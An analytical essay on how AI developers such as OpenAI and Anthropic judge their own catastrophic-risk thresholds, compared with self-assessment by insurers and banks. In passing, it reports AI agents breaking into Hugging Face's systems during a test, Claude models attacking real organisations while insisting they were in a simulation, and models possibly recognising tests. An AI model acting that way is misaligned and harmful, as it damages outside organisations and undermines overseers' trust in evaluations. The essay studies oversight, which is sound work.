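In the summer of 2026, OpenAI assessed the hacking ability of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. No model had yet reached Critical.

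According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first had to choose its tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections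 and turned an ordinary user account on the operating system into one with full control.

The results also depend on how many attempts testers allow. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a difficult attack, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while one who allows 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Restrictions matter too, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless. OpenAI made the more cautious choice by reporting Astra's results with the access it plans to give people who defend computer systems, instead of the stricter settings for ordinary users.

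OpenAI then compared the results with the threshold and concluded that Astra was Critical. A company that wanted a milder verdict could have argued that one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems.

That verdict did not prevent a release, because the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that they did. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards, such as automated filters, would have to stop the other 8.5%. If the filters caught 90% of requests whether or not the model refused them, fewer than 1% would get through. But a request that fools the model may be more likely to fool the filters too, so multiplying the two failure rates can make the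 safeguards look stronger than they are.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried in 56% of the tests. But a model may behave differently outside a test, and even zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### What "cannot rule out" means

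OpenAI gave its first assessment of Astra on 7 August, after a few days of testing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it began the release two days later.

When a developer adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, it reverses the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that the model has crossed it. A developer that adds safeguards unless that chance is below 5% must add them, while one that waits until the chance is above 50% can carry on as before. The precautionary approach is safer, but readers can infer little from the verdict about how likely the developer thinks it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

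In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with that model in September 2026, Anthropic treats the first threshold as reached but not the second.

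No single test can settle whether a model "significantly" helps an amateur or can replace an expert. A developer can test parts of the work, such as planning an experiment, but it can't ask volunteers to build and release a weapon.

### When is a speed-up a doubling?

People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed another of its thresholds, even though this one includes a number. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling.

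The policy defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the rate means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on other factors, such as computing power.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development depend heavily on the measure used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval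 of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval includes 2, so nobody could rule out a doubling on this measure. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. A developer would therefore conclude that it had reached the threshold if it only needed to be unable to rule out a doubling, but not if it needed a doubling to be more likely than not.

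Anthropic and METR reached several verdicts within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Verdict on the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Not reached, with a speed-up of less than 2 |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | Plausibly reached by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not reached by this model, but uncertain |
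| 10 November | Anthropic's revised share prospectus | Reached, based on expected future models |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of these changes. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the unredacted August report and thought the public version understated it. Yet most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. The disagreement was more about a label than about danger, since METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

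The last two verdicts don't contradict each other either, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. It makes sense to consider expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research has happened. But Anthropic redacts some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check a verdict based on them.

Thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions of the research and novel-weapons thresholds. The new wording may be better, but it makes August's verdict harder to compare with February's.

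### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has to combine many judgments to estimate the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In the August report, for example, Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" and that, if such misalignment existed, its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that these mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of prevention. The remaining risk is 2% times 40%, or 0.8%. If the first figure is really 5%, the risk rises to 2%. The judgments may also be linked, because a model that can hide its aims from testers may be good at evading safeguards too. If the safeguards then work only 10% of the time, the original 0.8% becomes 1.8%. A few reasonable judgments can therefore more than double the result. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models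 recognise tests more often than it believes.

Developers sometimes assess a new model's risk by comparing it with an older model. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, reasoning that it showed no new alignment problems and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This method saves work, but an error in the first assessment carries over into the second.

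Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during security exercises. One model, Mythos 5, kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It still attacked when Anthropic edited the record of the exercise to make this even clearer. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. The Opus 5.5 card in September used the new rating.

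*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that in the same August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, and raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company had therefore unknowingly overestimated how much protection the filters gave.

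### What hangs on the verdict

A severe verdict can delay a model or limit who may use it. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

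Anthropic has other options between releasing a model and withholding it. In September it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. In August Anthropic had said it had no plans to release an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model, though it continued development more broadly.

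Until February 2026, the stated consequences were stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, explaining that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

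This argument depends on what competitors would do. If they would continue anyway, a pause by one company might achieve little. If some would follow, or if a pause would persuade governments to act, dropping the pledge gives up a chance to slow everyone down. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't keep.

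Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the research threshold. It can end the delay once it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Removing the pledge reduced the consequences Anthropic faced for judging its risks to be severe. When it decided in November that it had crossed the research threshold, its policy called for more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and external review of its Risk Reports, but not for an automatic halt.

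### Commercial pressure on the verdict

A delay can still be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Growth had slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, and freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best commercial ones. Since late 2025, the company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for even if its next model is late. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to less cautious competitors.

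Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 10 November, it announced in its prospectus that it had crossed the research threshold. On 19 November, it sold the shares, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

Given the timing, the share sale may have made Anthropic more candid, but the verdict could also attract investors. Companies that sell shares in the United States can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the verdict in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. However, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. A company with such a plan may lose little by telling investors that AI is about to double its rate of progress.

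Developers can have competing incentives in other risk judgments too. Calling a model dangerous advertises its power but brings restrictions that annoy customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also on staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The assessment needs the approval of these two bodies only if Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it.

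The trust can also ask for an outside review. It had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. Anthropic chooses its reviewers with the trust's approval, and they cannot have a financial interest in the company.

Outside review has already found weak reasoning in one developer's estimate. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests.

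METR's access still depends on permission. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, although METR could disclose that it had. In September Anthropic promised to go further and embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's other proposals for slowing AI development apply only if the rest of the industry takes part.

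Anthropic also assesses its own progress on safety. In October it declared that it had met a goal to find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside participants in its reward programme could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison covering its filters for biological weapons, while the policy's plan for the research threshold refers to the company's safeguards in general.

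In late September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

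Developers still choose the thresholds and the tests, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor to check their conclusions. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $1 million every 16 minutes.

The framework that Anthropic must legally follow may also be weaker than the one it publicises. The company handles legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's approach to regulation, that its compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could abandon some of its strictest public promises without breaking SB 53.

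The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives large companies a much stronger reason to comply than California's penalty does.

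Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, a developer can meet its duties under SB 53 without letting any outsider repeat its tests or challenge its reading of the results.

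## What does the insurance evidence predict for AI developers, and where does the comparison fail?

An AI developer that assesses its own catastrophic risk is in a similar position to an insurer that sets its own loss reserve. Both choose an estimate that can cost them money, and both know more than the outsiders who rely on that estimate. If those conditions cause the bias in reserves, developers' risk assessments should show similar patterns. The research on insurers doesn't cover AI companies, so the six predictions below are inferences from it.

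Banks offer a way to check whether the patterns extend beyond insurance, because regulators let them measure some of their own risks too.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Large banks use a figure called value-at-risk to estimate how much their traders could lose. At the 99% level, it is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply a ten-day version of the figure by at least three to set the capital a bank must hold against its trading, so a lower estimate immediately frees capital. If the bank's losses exceed its estimate too often, the multiplier rises to as much as four.

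*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared these estimates with the trading results of large US, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank's losses should exceed an accurate estimate on 1% of trading days, or 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. The actual average was 0.54, which suggests that banks reported honestly on average, but losses exceeded the estimates more often at banks that were short of capital. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the months that followed.

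The average also hid a large change over time. Banks' losses exceeded their estimates 0.09 times a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 times a quarter from 2007 to 2009, so the estimates were least reliable during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed them.

A bank with a poor risk model might lose capital and keep breaching its loss estimates without meaning to mislead anyone. To distinguish this from deliberate understatement, Begley and colleagues looked at the fifth breach in a year, when regulators become stricter. Banks just above that line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A risk model is unlikely to get suddenly worse at the fifth breach. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank above the line has already faced many of the consequences of crossing it, so it has less to lose by understating its risk again.

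Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found similar behaviour in lending. After Germany let banks use their own models to set capital requirements, banks understated the risk of their loans, and those that gained more from doing so understated it more. In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. Sizova, using a larger sample than Begley and colleagues, also reports that banks understate their trading risk.

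These studies make it more likely that the insurance findings apply to self-assessment in general. They are a weaker guide to AI developers, because a bank can check its estimate against a new result every trading day, while a developer has no such frequent check on its estimate of catastrophic risk.

### Verdicts just below a threshold

The insurance evidence predicts that developers will understate risk most when a model is close to a threshold that would trigger an expensive duty. Insurers close to a fourth unusual IRIS ratio under-reserved more than other weak insurers did. Similar evidence at an AI developer would be a run of results just short of a threshold, or a developer narrowing a definition after a model comes close to meeting it. If developers treated ambiguous results as crossing the threshold, that would count against the prediction.

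Anthropic's August 2026 verdict on AI research is the closest case so far to what the insurance evidence predicts. Anthropic put the speed-up below the threshold of 2, and METR calculated 1.97. The evidence predicts a verdict just under the threshold, but an honest estimate could also have been 1.97. Less than three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, which counts against the prediction because crossing it called for more work on security and monitoring under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's verdict that Astra was Critical also counts against the prediction, because the wording of the threshold left room for a milder verdict.

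A better test would be for a developer to reassess an old model soon after changing what a severe verdict requires the developer to do. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, which reduced the consequences of a severe verdict for the company, and its verdicts did become more severe over the next nine months. But its models also became much more capable, which could explain the change by itself.

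The bank study suggests that it matters whether a threshold depends on how often past estimates failed, as it does for bank penalties, or on the current estimate, as it does for capability thresholds. If regulators penalised developers for past risk estimates that proved too low, the penalty might deter a developer from underestimating risk, but less so after it had been penalised once.

### Developers under pressure

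Weak insurers under-reserve more than strong ones, and banks understate their risk more when they are short of capital. Developers under greater pressure should therefore rate similar models as less risky. That pressure could come from a shortage of money, a competitor's lead or an upcoming share sale. A researcher could test this by comparing how leading and trailing developers rate the risk of models of similar ability. The opposite result is also possible, because insurers that outsiders already knew to be weak became more cautious after storms.

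Anthropic was under unusual pressure to look safe in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared what NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes as possibly the biggest initial share sale ever. Yet before it sold the shares, it announced that it had crossed the research threshold. This is evidence against a simple version of the prediction, but the sale also exposed Anthropic to lawsuits over misleading statements, which added pressure to be candid.

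Anthropic gave Congress a milder account. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that thezvi repeats, the company wrote that the incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations resulted from misconfiguration and were not "evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this claim, and in its August Risk Report it called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope. A company that wants to avoid strict laws has reason to reassure legislators, though one letter is weak evidence of a pattern.

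### When a severe verdict is useful

Insurers with large tax bills tend to over-reserve, because higher reserves reduce their taxes. If developers respond to incentives in the same way, they would overstate danger when caution requires little sacrifice or alarm is useful to them, and understate it when a finding of severe risk would block a product.

A critic can easily make this prediction impossible to disprove by calling any risk estimate biased, whether it is low or high. Eastman's study of insurers' bonuses had the same weakness. To avoid it, researchers would need to write down what a developer stands to gain from a low or a high estimate before they see the developer's estimate.

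Precautionary designations, in which a developer treats a model as dangerous without having established that it is, are the natural test of this prediction. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity on this basis. It could still release the model and present it as unusually capable, so this designation fits the prediction. Astra fits less well. After OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities, it held back parts of the model's development, which was expensive. It then concluded from further tests that the model was Critical, so by its own tests the precaution did not overstate the danger.

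Precaution also produces false alarms, even when a developer's risk estimates are unbiased. A developer might add safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If each of ten models has a 30% chance of having crossed it, the developer will add safeguards to all ten, and on average seven won't have crossed it. An outsider who counted those seven as exaggerations would be wrong, because the developer never claimed that they had probably crossed the threshold.

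Outsiders would need full access to designated models to test them for overstatement. The prediction would gain support if they often found models far below the threshold, mainly where the label helped with sales or lobbying. It would be weaker if developers were equally precautionary about thresholds that block a release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered the charge of self-interest by listing choices that cost the company money. According to thezvi, these include supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology requests aggressively and delaying a Mythos model. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, but a company choosing its own examples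 will naturally pick expensive ones.

### In-house and outside verdicts

Among weak, unlisted insurers, under-reserving was greater at those whose own employees certified the reserve than at those that used outside actuaries. This suggests that AI developers will give lower estimates of their own catastrophic risk than outside experts who see the same evidence. The prediction would be wrong if the outside experts' estimates were lower about as often as they were higher.

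METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in both of its reviews of automated research, although it found the first report's argument inadequate and thought the models in the second had plausibly crossed the threshold. This is limited support for the prediction, because METR was stricter about the reasoning and the threshold but not about how dangerous the models were.

The agreement may also come partly from a lack of expertise. Anthropic uses AI research as an early warning for dangerous automation in other fields because AI research is the field it believes it understands best. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls this assumption likely correct but says METR did not investigate it deeply because METR lacks the relevant expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Large auditors seem to have had a similar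 problem when they audited insurers without expert actuaries.

Anthropic also chooses its reviewers. If developers pick lenient reviewers, the reviewers' assessments will match the developers' own even when both understate the risk, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

### Revisions in one direction

Insurers often revise their loss estimates in the same direction for years, as they have in workers' compensation and commercial vehicle insurance. If AI developers start with estimates of catastrophic risk that are too low and correct them slowly, those estimates will probably keep rising.

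An unbiased estimate shouldn't have a predictable revision. Let $\hat{R}_t$ be a developer's estimate at date $t$ of the risk from a fixed set of models over a fixed period. Then

$$E\left[\hat{R}_{t+1} - \hat{R}_t \mid \text{what the developer knows at } t\right] = 0$$

A developer that expects to raise its risk estimate next year should raise it now. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, five upward revisions in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Such a run should be even less likely for a rare danger, because each month without an incident is slight evidence of safety. An unbiased estimate should therefore usually fall slightly and occasionally jump.

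Anthropic's published estimates have mostly gone up. In August 2026 it raised its ratings for two of the four risks it assesses, though neither went above "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Estimates of how much faster its models are improving also rose, from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included newer internal models (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

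Most of these increases don't test the prediction, because they cover new models. If the risk is growing, each estimate will be higher than the last even if every one was right at the time. Anthropic's higher estimate for known chemical and biological weapons does test the prediction, because the company was correcting its view of a past period after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters, but a single correction isn't enough to show a pattern.

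*A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2026) suggests what biased revisions might look like. It models a borrower who can look for errors in the accounting rule that determines when the lender takes control. The borrower always reports errors that make the business look worse than it is, but reports errors that make it look better only when they are small. Correcting any error avoids a costly renegotiation later for both sides. But correcting one that makes the business look better also takes away an advantage the borrower has over the lender, and for large errors the borrower loses more than it saves.

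Applied to AI, the theory would predict that developers correct all their false alarms but only their small underestimates. Anthropic's two increases in August were both small, which fits, but they would also have been small if the risk really was low. The theory assumes that the lender can check a proposed correction for free, which outsiders can't do with an AI developer's internal data.

### Bias without deceit

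The last prediction is that developers' estimates will show these patterns even when nobody lies. HIH's managers mostly seem to have believed that their inadequate reserves were sufficient, and fixed formulas reproduced much of the reserving cycle. The prediction would be wrong if internal records usually showed that developers with biased estimates had hidden more pessimistic ones.

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research shows how an ordinary procedure can bias an estimate. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at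 45% would have given the same answer, but Anthropic used the answers to support a rating of "very low".

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then indicated that the model did not meet the threshold. The fifth never answered directly. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that the survey's title and wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. One table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

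Checking only the alarming answers biases the result even if every conversation is fair. Suppose 100 employees answer whether a model meets a threshold. Fifty believe it does, but ten people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box, so the first count is still 50 to 50. If the company contacts only those who ticked "yes", it corrects the ten who meant "no" but misses the ten who ticked "no" and meant "yes", and the count becomes 40 to 60.

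People outside Anthropic who don't share its incentives have also underestimated AI progress. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If many companies' estimates are too low at once, a shared mistake could be the reason, as with the US insurers that under-reserved together from 1997 to 2001.

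### Why an AI verdict is harder to test than a reserve

A reserve is a sum of money, so a researcher can see whether an insurer missed by 2% or by 20%. Most AI developers' verdicts are categories, so outsiders can't tell how biased the underlying estimates are. Suppose a developer declares a threshold crossed when it thinks the chance of that is above 50%. If wishful thinking lowers its estimate from 40% to 10%, the verdict stays the same, but a smaller drop from 55% to 45% changes it. A rating of "low" risk also has no agreed numerical value, so no outcome can clearly contradict it, and even a catastrophe could be bad luck.

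There are also very few developers. In the earlier example, a comparison of 400 insurers with 400 others could detect a 5% bias when ordinary errors had a standard deviation of 30%. About a dozen AI companies have adopted risk frameworks. With six in each group, the standard error of the difference would be

$$30 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}} \approx 17$$

percentage points, so a bias would have to reach about 35% to stand out. Even this assumes numerical estimates that don't influence each other, while developers use similar tests and read each other's reports. Most of the evidence so far also comes from Anthropic, partly because it lets METR examine it. A more secretive company could be more biased and look better.

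An insurer that cuts its reserve by 5 raises its reported surplus by 5 before tax, so it gains from even a small bias. No capital requirement depends on an AI developer's risk assessment. The developer gains from a milder assessment mainly when that changes what it must do, so it may often have no incentive to bias the estimate. But a developer may also bear less of the loss when it underestimates risk. An insurer that under-reserves must eventually pay the claims and report the missing expense, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe may fall on people outside the company, and the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

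Another difference is that a reserve covers events that have already happened, so setting it higher hardly changes what they cost, whereas a high estimate of future risk should prompt a developer to make catastrophe less likely. Suppose a model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe without further safeguards and 0.1% with them. If the developer estimates 1% and adds the safeguards, its estimate will later look ten times too high, even though it was useful and was correct for the model without them.

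### Twenty years without a catastrophe

The biggest difference is that insurers get far more evidence about whether their estimates were right. An insurer learns the cost of thousands of accidents a year, while an AI developer may operate for decades without a catastrophe, whether its estimate of the risk is right or badly wrong.

If each developer has a catastrophe risk of $p$ a year and every developer-year is independent, the chance of no catastrophe in $n$ developer-years is $(1-p)^n$. Ten developers operating for two years make up 20 developer-years.

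| True risk per developer per year | Chance of no catastrophe in 20 developer-years | Chance of none in 300 developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |

A clean record of 20 developer-years is thus only 1.2 times as likely under a 0.1% risk as under a 1% risk. Someone who first thought the two risks equally probable should now give the lower one a probability of only about 55%. The record can't rule out even a 10% risk with much confidence.

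If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a record without one would become unlikely only after about 300 developer-years, or 25 years for a dozen developers. By then the models would have changed so much that the early record would be little help in estimating the current risk. A catastrophe would be more informative, since at least one within 20 developer-years is about nine times as likely at a 1% annual risk as at 0.1%, but the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

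Researchers therefore need something that happens more often than a catastrophe and still tests the developer's judgment. Four partial substitutes follow.

### Testing what a model supposedly can't do

Developers often justify a low risk estimate by arguing that a model can't do some dangerous task. Outsiders can check that claim after the model is released. METR did this informally with Opus 4.6, agreeing that the risk was very low partly because people had used the model for months and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

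A more systematic version would count how many claims outsiders disprove. If a developer makes 50 such claims and is 95% confident in each, two or three should turn out false. If that confidence were justified and the claims were independent, the chance of ten or more being false would be less than one in 1,000. Counting could therefore reveal overconfidence within months. It could also reveal exaggeration, if outsiders with full access can't reproduce the abilities that prompted a precautionary designation.

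A developer could defeat the test by making vague claims, or by adding easy ones to raise its score. It could also give outsiders only the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests and so appears less capable. Honest developers would sometimes fail because people find better ways to use a model after its release, just as an insurer's reserve can prove too low after an unexpected court ruling. The test also covers only abilities, and a model may be able to help with an attack that nobody attempts.

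### Forecasting smaller incidents

A developer could also forecast events that are serious but not catastrophic, such as attempts by its models to reach systems they have no permission to use, or dangerous requests that get past its filters. Suppose it forecasts four such incidents in a year and 12 occur. If the forecast were accurate and incidents were independent, 12 or more would occur in about one year in 1,000, so a single year like this would be strong evidence that the forecast was too optimistic.

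The obvious way for a developer to improve its score is to look less carefully for failures. Anthropic missed the gap in its filters for eleven months, apparently by accident, and any harmful requests that got through during that time would not have counted as known failures. A developer could also define incidents narrowly or deliberately forecast too many.

The choice of data can spoil a test of this kind, as it has at banks. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their value-at-risk models against profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day, although the models were not meant to cover these. Say a bank's estimate is 10 and its positions lose 12, which should count as a breach. If the bank also earns 3 in fees, it records a loss of 9 and passes. They concluded that this can let faulty models pass and significantly reduce the capital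 banks must hold. An AI developer could do something similar by counting only the incidents that remain after its staff have stepped in.

Even perfect forecasts of small incidents might not carry over to catastrophes. An insurer can predict ordinary injury claims well and still miss asbestos.

### A second estimate from outside

An independent estimate can be compared with the developer's own without waiting for an outcome. If outsiders who saw the same data repeatedly estimated a higher risk than the developer did, that would be evidence of bias.

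METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to this so far. METR worked with internal test scores, computing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. It then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can read METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, for example, but most of the reasoning behind the figure is missing, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

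Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. This reasonable concern justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. Insurance regulators, for example, receive a confidential summary of the actuary's figures. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could also let officials see the evidence confidentially.

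Access also varies between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with that level of access can find weak arguments but not evidence the developer left out, much as an actuary can't find claims that are missing from the data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but allowed it without redactions. Even a seldom-used veto would distort the record, because it would block the most critical reviews.

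Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Amodei has compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He says an auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

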